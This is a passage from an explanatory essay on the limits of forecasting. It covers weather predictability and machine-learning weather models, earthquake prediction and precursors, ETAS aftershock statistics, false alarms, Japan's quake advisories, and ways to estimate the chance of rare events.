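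Researchers at ECMWF are also trying to forecast without the analysis. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned model that makes forecasts directly from observations. If this works well enough, it will replace the physical model and the separate assimilation step, but it will still need satellite observations.

### The arithmetic of error growth

A small error in the analysis grows because the atmosphere is chaotic, which means that two nearly identical states develop into very different ones. Suppose the error doubles every two days and starts at 1/32 of its maximum. It is 1/16 after two days, 1/8 after four, 1/4 after six and 1/2 after eight. After ten days it reaches the maximum, and the forecast is useless. In general,

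days until useless = doubling time × log₂(maximum error / starting error)

Halving the starting error to 1/64 adds one doubling, which takes two more days. Every further halving adds another two days, however good the measurements already are.

The "maximum" has a precise meaning. When a forecast no longer has any connection with the actual weather, its typical error is √2 times that of always forecasting the long-run average. That is 41% larger, as ECMWF shows, because the forecast's own variations now add to those of the weather. A single forecast therefore becomes worse than the long-run average before its error reaches the maximum. In this example it happens half a doubling earlier, or one day:

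| Starting error, as a share of the maximum | Worse than the long-run average after | Useless after |
|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 9 days | 10 days |
| 1/64 | 11 days | 12 days |
| 1/128 | 13 days | 14 days |
| 1/1,024 | 19 days | 20 days |

To double the range from ten days to twenty, meteorologists would have to make the starting error 32 times smaller.

The same rule equates a 10% reduction in error with a gain of 0.3 days, close to the third of a day by which learned models lead. The rule doesn't hold everywhere. Haiden and Chevallier equate a 10% improvement in precipitation forecasts with half a day to a full day. Real errors grow more slowly as they approach their maximum, and precipitation errors probably reach it sooner.

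### Why the limit might be finite

If forecast errors always took the same time to double, precise enough measurements could in principle allow forecasts however far ahead, even for next year. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969) that the atmosphere may not allow this, because errors grow faster at smaller scales.

An error in a thundercloud can spoil the forecast for that cloud within about an hour. It then spreads to the surrounding group of storms, then to a weather system, and eventually to the pattern of highs and lows across a hemisphere. Each stage takes longer than the one before. Better instruments remove the small-scale errors, but this skips only the shortest stages, so it extends the forecast only a little.

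As an invented example, suppose errors in systems half the size of the largest take five days to spoil the forecast of the largest ones. In the kind of turbulence Lorenz assumed, each halving of size shortens the corresponding time by a factor of about 0.63, so the times are 5 days, 3.2 days, 2.0 days, 1.3 days and so on. The first four add up to 11.4 days, which is how long a forecast lasts if we measure everything except systems one sixteenth of the largest size or smaller. The infinite series adds up to only 13.5 days, so measuring every remaining swirl perfectly would extend the forecast by about two days.

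The argument depends on how much energy small-scale motions contain. If they contain little enough, each stage takes about as long as the next, the series has no finite sum, and better measurements always let forecasters predict further ahead. Lorenz estimated, using the values he chose, that forecasters could predict cumulus clouds about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

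Vonich and Hakim trace the familiar two-week figure to earlier work by Charney and colleagues, who found in 1966 that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. They also note that Lorenz later accepted the criticism that his 1969 model lacked some processes that drive real weather systems. The model is therefore more useful as an illustration of the idea than as an estimate of the limit.

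Later estimates are somewhat longer. One common method treats a run of a detailed model as the truth and compares it with a second run from slightly different starting conditions. In such experiments, errors levelled off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2019 that reducing today's errors in the starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Present forecasts reach about ten days, so all these estimates leave room for improvement.

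### The challenge to the two-week limit

Vonich and Hakim worked backward from the actual weather of 2020, asking whether any starting state would have produced a good forecast of it a month ahead. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind, on a coarse one-degree grid.

They first ran the model from the standard analysis and compared its forecast with what had happened. They then calculated how each starting value had contributed to the error, adjusted all the values slightly and ran the model again. They repeated this many times, first for a two-day forecast and then for longer and longer ones. This is practical with a learned model because it runs quickly and software can trace errors backwards through it.

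They found adjustments that improved the forecast for each of the 732 starting times, and the average error at ten days fell by 86%. They tuned a smaller set of 61 over 32 days. For these, the anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and remained distinguishable from that of the untuned forecasts for 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in analyses.

One objection is that the learned model may lack the process that Lorenz thought decisive. *AI meets its match* (Sidik, 2023) reported on experiments by Selz and Craig, who found that tiny errors grow much more slowly in learned models than in reality. Such models miss the "butterfly effect", in which a minute disturbance quickly grows into a large one. This hardly affects today's forecasts, because measurement errors are still large enough to make the butterfly effect negligible. It matters a great deal for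 estimating how far ahead weather can ultimately be predicted, since a model in which tiny errors grow too slowly could make the atmosphere seem more predictable than it is.

Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared their results with the real atmosphere, not with another run of the same model. They argue that if small-scale errors destroyed all large-scale predictability within two weeks, no starting state should have given a good forecast for a month. They suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on the large-scale pattern.

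That reply holds only if the adjusted starting states are closer to the truth. The adjustments might instead exploit peculiarities of GraphCast to steer it towards an outcome the researchers already knew. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei. Its error fell by at most 21%, after four days, by which point GraphCast's had fallen by 62%, and some of its forecasts got worse. Technical mismatches between the models caused part of the difference, but much of the improvement was probably specific to GraphCast.

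A follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), left the starting state alone and adjusted the model separately for each of 36 dates. Adjusting about 0.25% of the model's parameters reduced the ten-day error by 86%, as adjusting the starting state had done. Changing only 0.004% of them reduced it by 71%. The atmosphere's laws were the same on all 36 dates, so the better fits don't show that each adjustment corrected the model's physics. Changing either the starting state or the model can evidently produce a good fit to a known outcome, so the fit alone doesn't show which one was wrong.

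They then adjusted the starting state and GraphCast together, using Pangu-Weather as a check. They kept a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. Otherwise, they could keep only the change to GraphCast. With this restriction, the adjusted starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 31%, compared with 79% without it, while Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14% to 21%. The gap between the models shrank from 64 percentage points to 10.

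The surviving improvement is more likely to reflect genuine errors in the analysis, but it isn't independent confirmation of them, because Pangu-Weather was used to help choose the changes and both models were trained on the same historical data. A stronger test would use a third model and observations that neither of the first two had used. Vonich and Hakim now say that possible overfitting makes their earlier reading of the 30-day result less certain. The two-week limit is therefore open to question, but nobody has shown that the true limit is a month.

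### Why a tuned hindcast is not a forecast

A *hindcast* is a forecast of something that has already happened. It can be a fair test if the forecaster uses only information available at the time. Vonich and Hakim deliberately broke this condition in their experiments by using the weather of the next 32 days to choose the starting state. They say that nobody yet knows how to find such a state in advance.

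If 1,024 people each write down a different sequence of ten coin tosses, one of them will get all ten right. We can identify that person only afterwards, and their guesses about the next ten tosses will be no better than anyone else's. Tuning a weather model is a less extreme case, because one starting state has to reproduce a month of global weather, which contains about 60 times as many numbers as the starting state, but it is just as hard to choose the right one in advance.

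Two of the original results show how far the method is from practical use. When Vonich and Hakim applied the average adjustment to their own cases, it reduced the error by only 1 to 2% over 30 days, so meteorologists would gain little from applying it to tomorrow's analysis. Most of the adjustments for temperature and wind also stopped resembling earlier ones within a day or two. Almost all the benefit came from details specific to each date, which could be learned only from the later weather.

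Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that researchers can always construct a model that fits a past event, so a successful prediction is much better evidence for a theory than a successful explanation. This applies to any field in which people explain events after they happen. The weather experiments show where forecasts might improve, but they don't yet help anyone who wants to know next month's weather.

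### What nobody can measure on a fault

An earthquake happens when the two sides of a fault, held together by friction, suddenly slip. Plate motion slowly adds stress until it exceeds what friction can hold at some point on the fault. To calculate when that will happen, a seismologist would need to know the stress and friction across the whole fault surface, including how water in the rock reduces the friction.

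No instrument can map the stress on a fault or the fault's strength at the depths where most damaging earthquakes start. Satellites and GPS stations measure how the ground surface moves, often to within millimetres. Seismologists use these measurements to estimate where a fault is locked and how fast strain is building up. This gives them the rate at which stress increases, averaged over kilometres of fault, but not how much stress is already there or how much more each patch can bear. A scientific borehole near Parkfield reached the San Andreas Fault about 3 km down and let scientists study the rock directly, but only at one spot on a fault where Parkfield's earthquakes rupture tens of kilometres.

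A hypothetical example shows how precise the measurements would have to be. Suppose a fault slips whenever the stress on it has risen by 3 million pascals since its last earthquake, and plate motion adds 20,000 pascals a year. It would then slip every 150 years. A seismologist who knew how much more stress the fault could take to within 300,000 pascals (10% of the total) could predict the next earthquake to within 15 years. Predicting the day would require knowing it to within about 55 pascals, the pressure under 6 mm of water. The example understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the stress rises steadily and that the breaking point never changes.

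Seismologists therefore can't start with an analysis of the fault's present state and run it forward, as weather forecasters do with the atmosphere. An ensemble would have to cover so many possible states that it would barely narrow down the date. Data assimilation can't make up for this either. A weather model's errors show up within hours and can be corrected with the next observations, but a fault may produce no large earthquake for centuries, so seismologists have far less data for correcting a model.

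An earthquake's magnitude is also hard to forecast. A rupture begins on a small patch of a fault, and its final size depends on how far it spreads. If large earthquakes start in the same way as small ones, even someone who could detect the first moment of slip wouldn't know which was coming. In *Frequent observations of identical onsets of large and small earthquakes* (2019), the seismologist Satoshi Ide compared records from northern Japan and found many cases in which the first seismic waves of a larger earthquake were almost identical to those of a small one from the same place. There may still be differences that his instruments could not detect.

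### Parkfield and the search for precursors

Without a measurement of the fault's state, scientists can still try to predict earthquakes by looking for a regular cycle or for a *precursor*, a change that reliably appears shortly before an earthquake. They tried both at Parkfield.

The assumption of a regular cycle failed first. Earthquakes had struck in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, at intervals of 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. The forecast that another would come by 1993 treated the early 1934 earthquake as an exception. Without that exception, the intervals typically differ from their 22-year average by about seven years, which makes a window ending in 1993 look much too narrow. The next interval was 38 years.

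The instruments were still running when the earthquake finally came in 2004, which made it a very good test for precursors. Small earthquakes had preceded the main ones by 17 minutes in both 1934 and 1966, so many scientists hoped for a similar warning. None came, and the rupture started at the opposite end of the fault segment. Bakun and colleagues, in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (2005), found no obvious precursors of any kind and concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable. The earthquake was only magnitude 6, so this result doesn't rule out a detectable signal before much larger ones.

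Foreshocks remain the most convincing precursor. In February 1975 Chinese officials evacuated many people near Haicheng before a magnitude 7.3 earthquake, mainly because a swarm of smaller ones had shaken the area. The following year an earthquake at Tangshan killed more than 240,000 people, and no comparable swarm had preceded it. A foreshock looks like any other earthquake until a larger one follows. Two days before Japan's magnitude 9 earthquake of March 2011, an earthquake of about magnitude 7.3 struck nearby, and nobody could tell it was a foreshock. After such an event, seismologists can raise their estimate of the chance of a large earthquake for a few days, but the chance usually remains low.

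The most prominent recent claim concerned slow movement of the fault itself. Bletery and Nocquet, in *The precursory phase of large earthquakes* (2023), collected 3,026 GPS station records from the two hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. Slow slip at the starting point of an earthquake should push each station in a known direction, so Bletery and Nocquet measured how far each station had moved in that direction and added up the results. The sum grew faster and faster during the two hours, as expected if the faults had already begun to slip.

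The geologists Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard soon examined the data and published a rebuttal on their website, Earthquake Insights. Nearby GPS stations share some errors, for example from slight mistakes in the assumed positions of the satellites. When these errors make many stations appear to drift together, adding up their records strengthens the error instead of cancelling it. Bradley and Hubbard removed the shared drift from the records, and the apparent signal disappeared.

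This correction could in principle also remove real movement, if a fault pushed all the nearby stations the same way, so the rebuttal doesn't prove that there was no slip before these earthquakes. But it does show that the published signal cannot be taken as evidence of slip, since ordinary GPS errors would produce the same pattern.

Even a genuine signal would not have been enough for a warning, because it appeared only in the sum over many earthquakes, and no single set of records was clear enough to use. A warning system would also have to give few false alarms. If a fault produces a magnitude 7 earthquake once a century, there are about 438,000 two-hour periods between earthquakes. A detector that never missed an earthquake but gave a false alarm in one period out of 1,000 would produce about 438 false alarms for each earthquake. A study that looks only at the hours before earthquakes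 can't count these false alarms, just as judging Finley only on days with tornadoes would have left out the tornadoes he predicted that never came.

### Whether prediction is impossible or only beyond current instruments

*Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (1997), by Geller, Jackson, Kagan and Mulargia, is the strongest statement of the pessimistic view. It argues that the Earth's crust is always close to failure, so any small earthquake has some chance of growing into a large one. Whether it does depends on countless fine details of the rock over a large volume, which nobody could ever measure completely. On this view, large earthquakes have no special preparation stage that instruments could detect. More sensitive equipment would record more small earthquakes without showing which of them will grow.

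The optimists' main evidence comes from laboratories. When researchers press blocks of rock together and slowly push them sideways, a small area often begins to creep before the whole surface slips. If natural faults do the same, and if the creeping area is larger before larger earthquakes, sensitive instruments close to the fault could provide a warning. Past searches could have missed this creep because most instruments sit on the surface, many kilometres from where the slip begins, and many of the largest earthquakes start under the sea. But the laboratory results may not apply to natural faults, which are far larger and more uneven than the blocks. The creep before a large earthquake might be too small to detect or no different from the creep before a small one.

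The two sides expect different things from better instruments, so observations could decide between them. The optimists would be right if slow slip showed up before individual large earthquakes, was rare at other times and was larger when the coming earthquake was larger. Researchers would have to decide in advance what would trigger an alarm, then count every false alarm and miss. The alarms would also have to beat a forecast based on recent small earthquakes, which already give some information about where the next earthquakes are likely.

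It is harder to prove the pessimists right. If seafloor and borehole instruments recorded several great earthquakes from close by and detected nothing beforehand, this would show only that any precursor was too small for them to detect. Each such case would still lower the limit on how large a precursor could be, and one far too small to measure is useless for warnings. If ruptures that stop at magnitude 4 also continued to look the same at the start as those that reach magnitude 8, the case against predicting magnitude would be strong, even if seismologists could sometimes tell that a fault was about to slip.

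The evidence so far favours the pessimists about predicting earthquakes in practice, but it does not settle whether prediction is possible in principle. Parkfield counts against the idea that enough instruments would reveal an obvious warning signal, and Ide's results suggest that an earthquake's magnitude may not be determined when the rupture starts. Neither result comes from instruments that could detect very slight slip where a great earthquake starts, so both sides still rely partly on assumptions about what such instruments would show.

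## Counting the events: earthquake rates and other rare outcomes

Because seismologists can't measure how close a fault is to slipping, they base their forecasts on counts of past earthquakes. They use these counts to calculate how often earthquakes of a given size occur in a region and how much the chance of another rises after each one. They can check such forecasts quickly for small earthquakes, which are common, but only very slowly for the large ones that do most of the damage.

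### The Gutenberg–Richter law

The Gutenberg–Richter law relates the number of earthquakes to their magnitude:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more in a given region and period. The constant a reflects how active the region is, and b reflects how quickly the numbers fall as magnitude rises. Since b is usually close to 1, each extra unit of magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer. An active fault system has roughly 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 for every one of magnitude 6, according to the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011).

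Worldwide counts fit the law fairly well. About 17 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more occur in an average year, so the law predicts about 1,700 a year of magnitude 5 or more and 1.7 of magnitude 8 or more. The actual number of magnitude 8 or more is roughly one. If earthquakes struck independently of each other, the yearly count for magnitude 5 or more would typically vary by its square root, which is about 41, or 2%. The count for magnitude 8 or more would typically vary by 1.3, or about three quarters of its average. The law therefore forecasts the number of moderate earthquakes next year well, but the number of great earthquakes poorly. Real counts vary more than this because earthquakes come in clusters.

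Earthquake counts depart from the law at both ends of the magnitude scale. Instruments miss the smallest earthquakes (those below about magnitude 1.5 around L'Aquila in 2009), so counts of them are too low. Fault systems are too small to produce earthquakes of unlimited size, so at high magnitudes the numbers must eventually fall faster than the law implies. The Commission notes that the magnitude at which this happens can be hard to estimate.

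### Omori's law and the ETAS model

After a large earthquake, the rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time that has passed. Omori's law, in its modern form, is

n(t) = K / (t + c)^p

where n is the number of aftershocks per day, t is the number of days since the mainshock and p is close to 1. K sets the overall level, and the small constant c keeps the rate from being infinite at the start. If the rate is 100 a day after one day, it will be about 10 a day after ten days and 1 a day after 100 days. The decline is slower than it sounds: about 230 aftershocks strike between day 1 and day 10, and another 230 between day 10 and day 100.

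Larger earthquakes have more aftershocks, and the aftershocks also follow the Gutenberg–Richter law. In a few percent of cases, the later earthquake is larger than the one that triggered it, and the earlier one is then called a foreshock.

The *epidemic-type aftershock sequence* (ETAS) model combines these patterns. Every earthquake, however small, raises the rate of later ones, which in turn raise it further. Government agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland have adopted it, according to Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*. In the version they use, the expected rate at time t and place x is

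λ(t, x) = μ + Σ g(t − tᵢ, rᵢ, mᵢ)

and each earlier earthquake contributes

g(t, r, m) = k · exp[α(m − M₀)] · exp(−t/τ) / { (t + c)^(1+ω) · (r² + d · exp[γ(m − M₀)])^(1+ρ) }

The terms have the following meanings:

- μ is the background rate of earthquakes that no earlier earthquake triggered.
- Σ adds up the contributions of all earlier earthquakes. Number i struck at time tᵢ, at a distance rᵢ from x, with magnitude mᵢ.
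- k · exp[α(m − M₀)] makes larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks. M₀ is the smallest magnitude in the data.
- (t + c)^(1+ω) is Omori's decay with time, and exp(−t/τ) eventually brings the sequence to an end.
- The last bracket makes the effect weaker with distance. The term containing d is larger for larger earthquakes, so their aftershocks spread over a wider area.

Seismologists choose the constants that make the region's past earthquakes most probable under the model.

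As a simplified example of the model, suppose a region has 0.05 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more per day, or one every 20 days, and that a magnitude 6 earthquake adds 5/t per day, where t is the number of days since it struck. After one day the rate is 5.05 per day, about 100 times the background. The extra rate falls to 0.5 after ten days and to 0.05, the same as the background, after 100. If b is 1, one in 1,000 of these earthquakes will be of magnitude 6 or more, so the daily chance of an earthquake that large rises from 1 in 20,000 before the first one to about 1 in 200 a day after it.

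ETAS summarizes past patterns and leaves out much of the physics. In the model, an earthquake can only raise the rate of later ones, but a real earthquake can also relieve stress nearby. The standard version spreads aftershocks evenly in all directions, but real ones tend to line up along faults. Stockman and colleagues also cite evidence that foreshocks don't behave quite as the model assumes.

### Why most alarms are false

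Suppose a fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a large earthquake in any week, and a possible foreshock raises that chance a hundredfold, to 1%. If the authorities sounded an alarm every time this happened, 99 out of 100 alarms would be false.

Here is how a million weeks might look if a possible foreshock came before half of the large earthquakes:

| | Large earthquake follows | No large earthquake | Total |
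|---|---|---|---|
| Possible foreshock | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |
| No possible foreshock | 50 | 994,950 | 995,000 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

This signal is good by most standards, since it catches half of the earthquakes and appears in only 0.5% of the quiet weeks. But quiet weeks outnumber earthquake weeks by 9,999 to 1, so it still gives far more false alarms than correct ones. For half of the alarms to be correct, the signal would have to appear in no more than about 1 in 20,000 quiet weeks.

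Changing the alarm threshold would not solve the problem, because a stricter one reduces false alarms but misses more earthquakes. As the Commission points out, when the probability is always low, any rule for sounding alarms must have a high rate of at least one of these errors. The Commission recommends publishing the probability itself. One quiet week doesn't prove a 1% forecast wrong, because calibration can be judged only over many forecasts.

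As with Finley's tornado warnings, acting on a 1% chance is worthwhile if the precaution costs less than 1% of the loss it would prevent. Checking emergency supplies easily passes this test, but emptying a city for a week usually doesn't. *When are mitigation actions warranted* (2010) combined earthquake probabilities with costs and benefits for L'Aquila and found that evacuation is rarely cost-effective. It suggests that measures should target the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

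### L'Aquila in 2009

Small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila in January 2009, and the largest of the series, magnitude 4.1, came on 30 March. Meanwhile, Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician who measured radon gas, issued his own predictions. The Commission counted at least two of them, on 17 February and 30 March, as false alarms and found no evidence that he gave the authorities a valid prediction of the mainshock.

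Officials said that such swarms were common in the area and that the chance of a much larger earthquake remained small. On 31 March a government panel concluded that a series of small earthquakes was not "a sure precursor of a strong event". The magnitude 6.3 mainshock struck six days later.

The panel was correct that the swarm was not a sure sign of a larger earthquake, but residents needed to know how much it had raised the chance of one and what precautions were sensible at that level. Critics later argued that foreshocks are a genuine warning sign even though most apparent foreshocks are false alarms. The panel and its critics could both be right, since short-term probabilities, according to the Commission, can vary by orders of magnitude and still typically remain below 1% a day. The chance at L'Aquila could therefore have been much higher than normal and still small.

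Forecasters did much better after the mainshock. From 7 April, Italy's geophysics institute produced daily aftershock forecasts as a scientific test, and later analysis showed that the forecasts tracked the sequence with significant skill. The task was easier because thousands of aftershocks followed and everyone already knew which earthquake was the mainshock.

### Japan's advisories since 2024

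Japan now tells the public when the chance of a very large earthquake has risen. It issued its first advisory in August 2024, for the Nankai Trough off its southern coast. The meteorological agency lifted the advisory after a week, but by then people had bought up rice and cancelled hotel bookings, according to AFP's *Japan warns of 'huge' earthquake after powerful tremor* (2026).

A separate system, prompted partly by the foreshock of the 2011 earthquake, covers the northern Pacific coast. Mynavi News' *三陸沖M7.7の地震で「後発地震注意情報」 1週間、巨大地震に警戒* (2026) explains that the system's numbers come from worldwide records, in which about 1 in 100 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more were followed by one of magnitude 8 or more within seven days. The usual chance of an earthquake that large in a given week is about 1 in 1,000.

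The agency issued the first northern advisory after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on 8 December 2025 and the second after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake on 20 April 2026. Both gave a 1% chance for the following week and covered 182 municipalities. Officials asked people to carry on as normal but be ready to leave quickly, and stressed that the advisory was not a prediction, according to the Associated Press' *Earthquake sets off brief tsunami alert and a megaquake advisory* (2026). No earthquake of magnitude 8 followed either advisory.

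Another strong earthquake, of magnitude 7.2, struck off the same coast on 25 June (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Powerful 7.2-magnitude earthquake strikes off northern Japan. No tsunami warning*). One of magnitude 7.1 hit Kumamoto, in the southwest, in July (Xinhua, 2026, *7.1-magnitude earthquake hits southwest Japan, tsunami advisory issued*). Neither makes the April advisory a success, because both were too small and too late, and Kumamoto is far outside the area it covered.

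The two quiet weeks don't count against the 1% figure either. If it was right, there was a 98% chance that nothing would happen in either week. If the foreshocks made no difference and the weekly chance was still 0.1%, the chance of two quiet weeks was 99.8%. These probabilities are too close for two cases to show which figure is right.

The greater danger may be that people stop paying attention. The city of Rikuzentakata surveyed 1,000 residents after the second advisory, and 47% replied. According to 菅野 (2026), in *認知度は58％まで向上 北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報 市がアンケート結果公表*, 90% of respondents wanted the advisories to continue, but 31% had done nothing in response to the second. The head of the city's disaster office expected people to get used to the advisories, but he didn't yet know whether they would make a habit of checking their preparations or of doing nothing.

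The Japanese government puts the chance of a great Nankai Trough earthquake within 30 years at about 60% to 90% or higher, according to News On Japan's *Major Earthquake Could Strike Japan at Any Time*. As with the Los Angeles forecast, the chance over a short period is tiny, about 0.06% to 0.15% a week if the rate is constant.

### How many events a test needs

We can use the *likelihood ratio* to calculate how long it takes to find out which of two stated probabilities is right. This ratio is the probability of the observed outcomes under one forecast divided by their probability under the other. A ratio of 20 means the outcomes were 20 times as probable under the first forecast, which is fairly strong evidence for it.

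Suppose the true chance of rain is 30% a day and a rival forecaster says 20%. Each rainy day multiplies the ratio by 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. The average gain per day, on a logarithmic scale, is

0.3 × ln 1.5 + 0.7 × ln 0.875 = 0.028

To reach a ratio of 20, the gains must add up to ln 20, or 3.0, which takes about 106 days. In practice it takes longer because wet days tend to cluster, so each one gives less new information.

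Suppose a region has large earthquakes at a true rate of 2% a year, and a rival model puts the rate at 1%. Each earthquake doubles the likelihood ratio in favor of the true rate, and each passing year reduces it by about 1%. The natural logarithm of the ratio therefore grows by an average of 0.02 × ln 2 − 0.01 = 0.0039 a year, so the ratio takes about 780 years to reach 20. Even after that long, it would still be below 20 about half the time.

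About 16 earthquakes would strike during those 780 years. For rare events, that number depends only on how different the two rates are:

| True rate divided by rival rate | Earthquakes needed | Years at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 110 |
| 2 | 16 | 780 |
| 1.5 | 42 | 2,100 |
| 1.1 | 680 | 34,000 |

A very large error therefore shows up after a couple of events, but nobody will ever detect a 10% error in the rate of large earthquakes on a single fault. When a forecaster gives a precise probability for a rare event, it makes sense to ask how many such events they have seen.

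Pooling regions avoids the long wait. If 78 regions each have a true rate of 2% a year, ten years of records provide the same 780 years of observation. This works only if the earthquakes are independent. If 16 earthquakes came in pairs, with the first of each pair setting off the second in the next region, they would amount to only eight independent pieces of evidence.

Pooling also assumes the model is right or wrong in the same way everywhere. Suppose the true rate is 3% in half the regions and 1% in the other half. A model that predicts 2% for every region will get the total right but be wrong in each one. The pooled test shows how well the model does on average, so people in a particular region need a further reason to think the average applies to them.

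Seismologists can also gather evidence faster by testing a model on smaller earthquakes. This assumes that large earthquakes follow the same rules as small ones, which tests on small earthquakes can't confirm.

### Testing forecasts before the earthquakes happen

In a *prospective* test, the organisers collect the forecasts before the earthquakes happen, so nobody can tune a model to a known outcome, as they could with the weather hindcasts. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) traces the current system to a working group formed in California in 2001. Scientists received the same historical data and forecast the number of earthquakes in each of many small boxes, defined by place, period and magnitude. The organisers then compared these numbers with later earthquakes.

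The first of these tests, in California from 2006 to 2010, used 31 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more. By the calculation above, that many events are enough to distinguish two total rates that differ by a factor of about 1.6. The boxes also make it possible to test the forecast locations. The entry that did best on location forecast earthquakes near places where many small ones had already occurred.

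The project grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international network that runs such tests independently of the modellers. CSEP keeps the original forecasts, so anyone can score them again with better methods. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) proposes such methods and applies them to five models for Italy.

CSEP began its Italian experiment in August 2009 with eighteen forecasts for the next five and ten years. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) checked twelve of them against past earthquakes while the real test was under way. It discusses the trade-off between robust results and a short experiment, which arises because a short experiment records too few earthquakes.

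ETAS has done consistently well in CSEP's tests, including the prospective ones, according to Stockman and colleagues. Its success over a day or a week comes mainly from forecasting clusters of smaller earthquakes, because they make up most of the events. That success is much weaker evidence that ETAS can forecast when the next magnitude 8 will strike.

### Neural models against ETAS

Machine-learning researchers have tried to improve on ETAS with *neural point processes*, which learn the pattern of triggering from data instead of using a fixed formula. Researchers reported success with many of these models, but Stockman and colleagues found serious problems in a widely used test on Japanese earthquakes. The test excluded November 2010 to December 2011 as an outlier, which removed the magnitude 9 earthquake and its aftershocks. It also alternated between training and test periods, so a model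 could learn from aftershocks that came after the earthquakes it had to forecast. The researchers who used the test had also never compared their models with the full version of ETAS.

Stockman and colleagues therefore ran their own comparison on Californian data, using earlier years for training and later years for testing. The statewide data included 79,037 earthquakes for training and 23,059 from 2007 to January 2020 for testing. The comparison was retrospective, but the models were not trained on the test years.

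None of the five neural models did better than ETAS overall. Two of them could produce forecasts in the way that government agencies do. At the start of each day, each model simulated the next 24 hours 10,000 times. It passed if the actual earthquakes fell within the range of its simulations. A perfect model would pass on about 95% of days:

| Area | What was tested | ETAS | SMASH | DSTPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
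| All of California | Number | 95.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| | Location | 92.0% | 68.6% | 88.6% |
| Southern California | Number | 92.6% | 69.6% | 27.4% |
| | Location | 88.3% | 51.1% | 6.1% |
| San Jacinto fault zone, dense network | Number | 88.3% | 69.3% | 0.5% |
| | Location | 86.6% | 84.5% | 30.9% |

ETAS had the highest pass rate in every row. A second measure is how evenly outcomes are spread across the whole range of each forecast, where a more even spread is better. On that measure, however, DSTPP forecast the number of earthquakes better than ETAS in three of the five areas and data sets.

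The comparison was also somewhat unequal. ETAS used the magnitude of every earlier earthquake, while the neural models received no magnitudes and some used only the 20 most recent earthquakes. The neural models did worst after large earthquakes, when magnitude matters most. In quiet periods some did better than ETAS, probably because they could follow slow changes in the background rate, while ETAS treats that rate as constant. The results are stronger evidence against these particular models than against neural networks in general. Two earlier neural models that used magnitudes but not locations did moderately better than a version of ETAS that also ignored location.

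In the most dangerous days, just after the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of 2010, every model tested this way forecast too few aftershocks. The ETAS and SMASH forecasts began to improve after about a week, but DSTPP's stayed too low.

Stockman and colleagues recommend combining neural networks with the established laws. *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026) does this and compares the resulting model with standard ETAS on earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more.

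### Events that have rarely or never happened

When an event has never happened, a forecaster has to count something else. This applies to a magnitude 9 earthquake on a fault with no record of one, and to some harms people fear from AI. Forecasters commonly use three methods.

The *rule of three* puts an upper limit on the chance of an event that has not occurred in n independent trials with the same chance each time. The limit is about 3/n with 95% confidence, because if the chance were 3/n, n trials would pass without the event only about 5% of the time. For a fault with 150 years of records and no magnitude 9 earthquake, the limit is 2% a year.

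Even a rate of 2% a year means a 45% chance over the next 30 years. Likewise, Japan would need about 300 quiet advisories in a row before it could conclude that the chance after each one was below 1%. The rule fails when the trials are not alike. Stress builds on a locked fault, so 150 quiet years may mean the danger has grown.

*Laplace's rule* gives a single estimate instead of a limit. After s events in n trials, the estimated chance of an event in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For the same fault, this is 1/152, or 0.66% a year. The rule assumes that every chance from 0 to 100% was equally plausible before we saw any data. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.33%, because the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption when there are no events to go on.

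Laplace's rule also gives absurd results when applied to many kinds of event at once. If none of the 152 disasters on a list has happened in the past 150 years, the rule gives each a 1/152 chance of happening next year, so we should expect one of them next year.

The third method is to extrapolate from smaller events. Suppose a region has five earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more a year. With b = 1, the Gutenberg–Richter law gives one of magnitude 7 or more every 200 years. Counting small earthquakes provides much more information than the absence of large ones, but a small error in b has a larger effect the further we extrapolate. Here, the estimate would be one every 100 years if b were 0.9, and one every 400 years if b were 1.1.

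The pattern may also break down below the size of the event in question. Worldwide, the law implies an earthquake of magnitude 10 or more about every 59 years, but the largest on record, in Chile in 1960, was about magnitude 9.5. Extrapolation can also underestimate. Researchers who tested ETAS on the L'Aquila earthquake found that it forecast too few aftershocks when they had to extrapolate its triggering rate to a mainshock of that size. They concluded that the training data should include earthquakes about as large as the mainshock.

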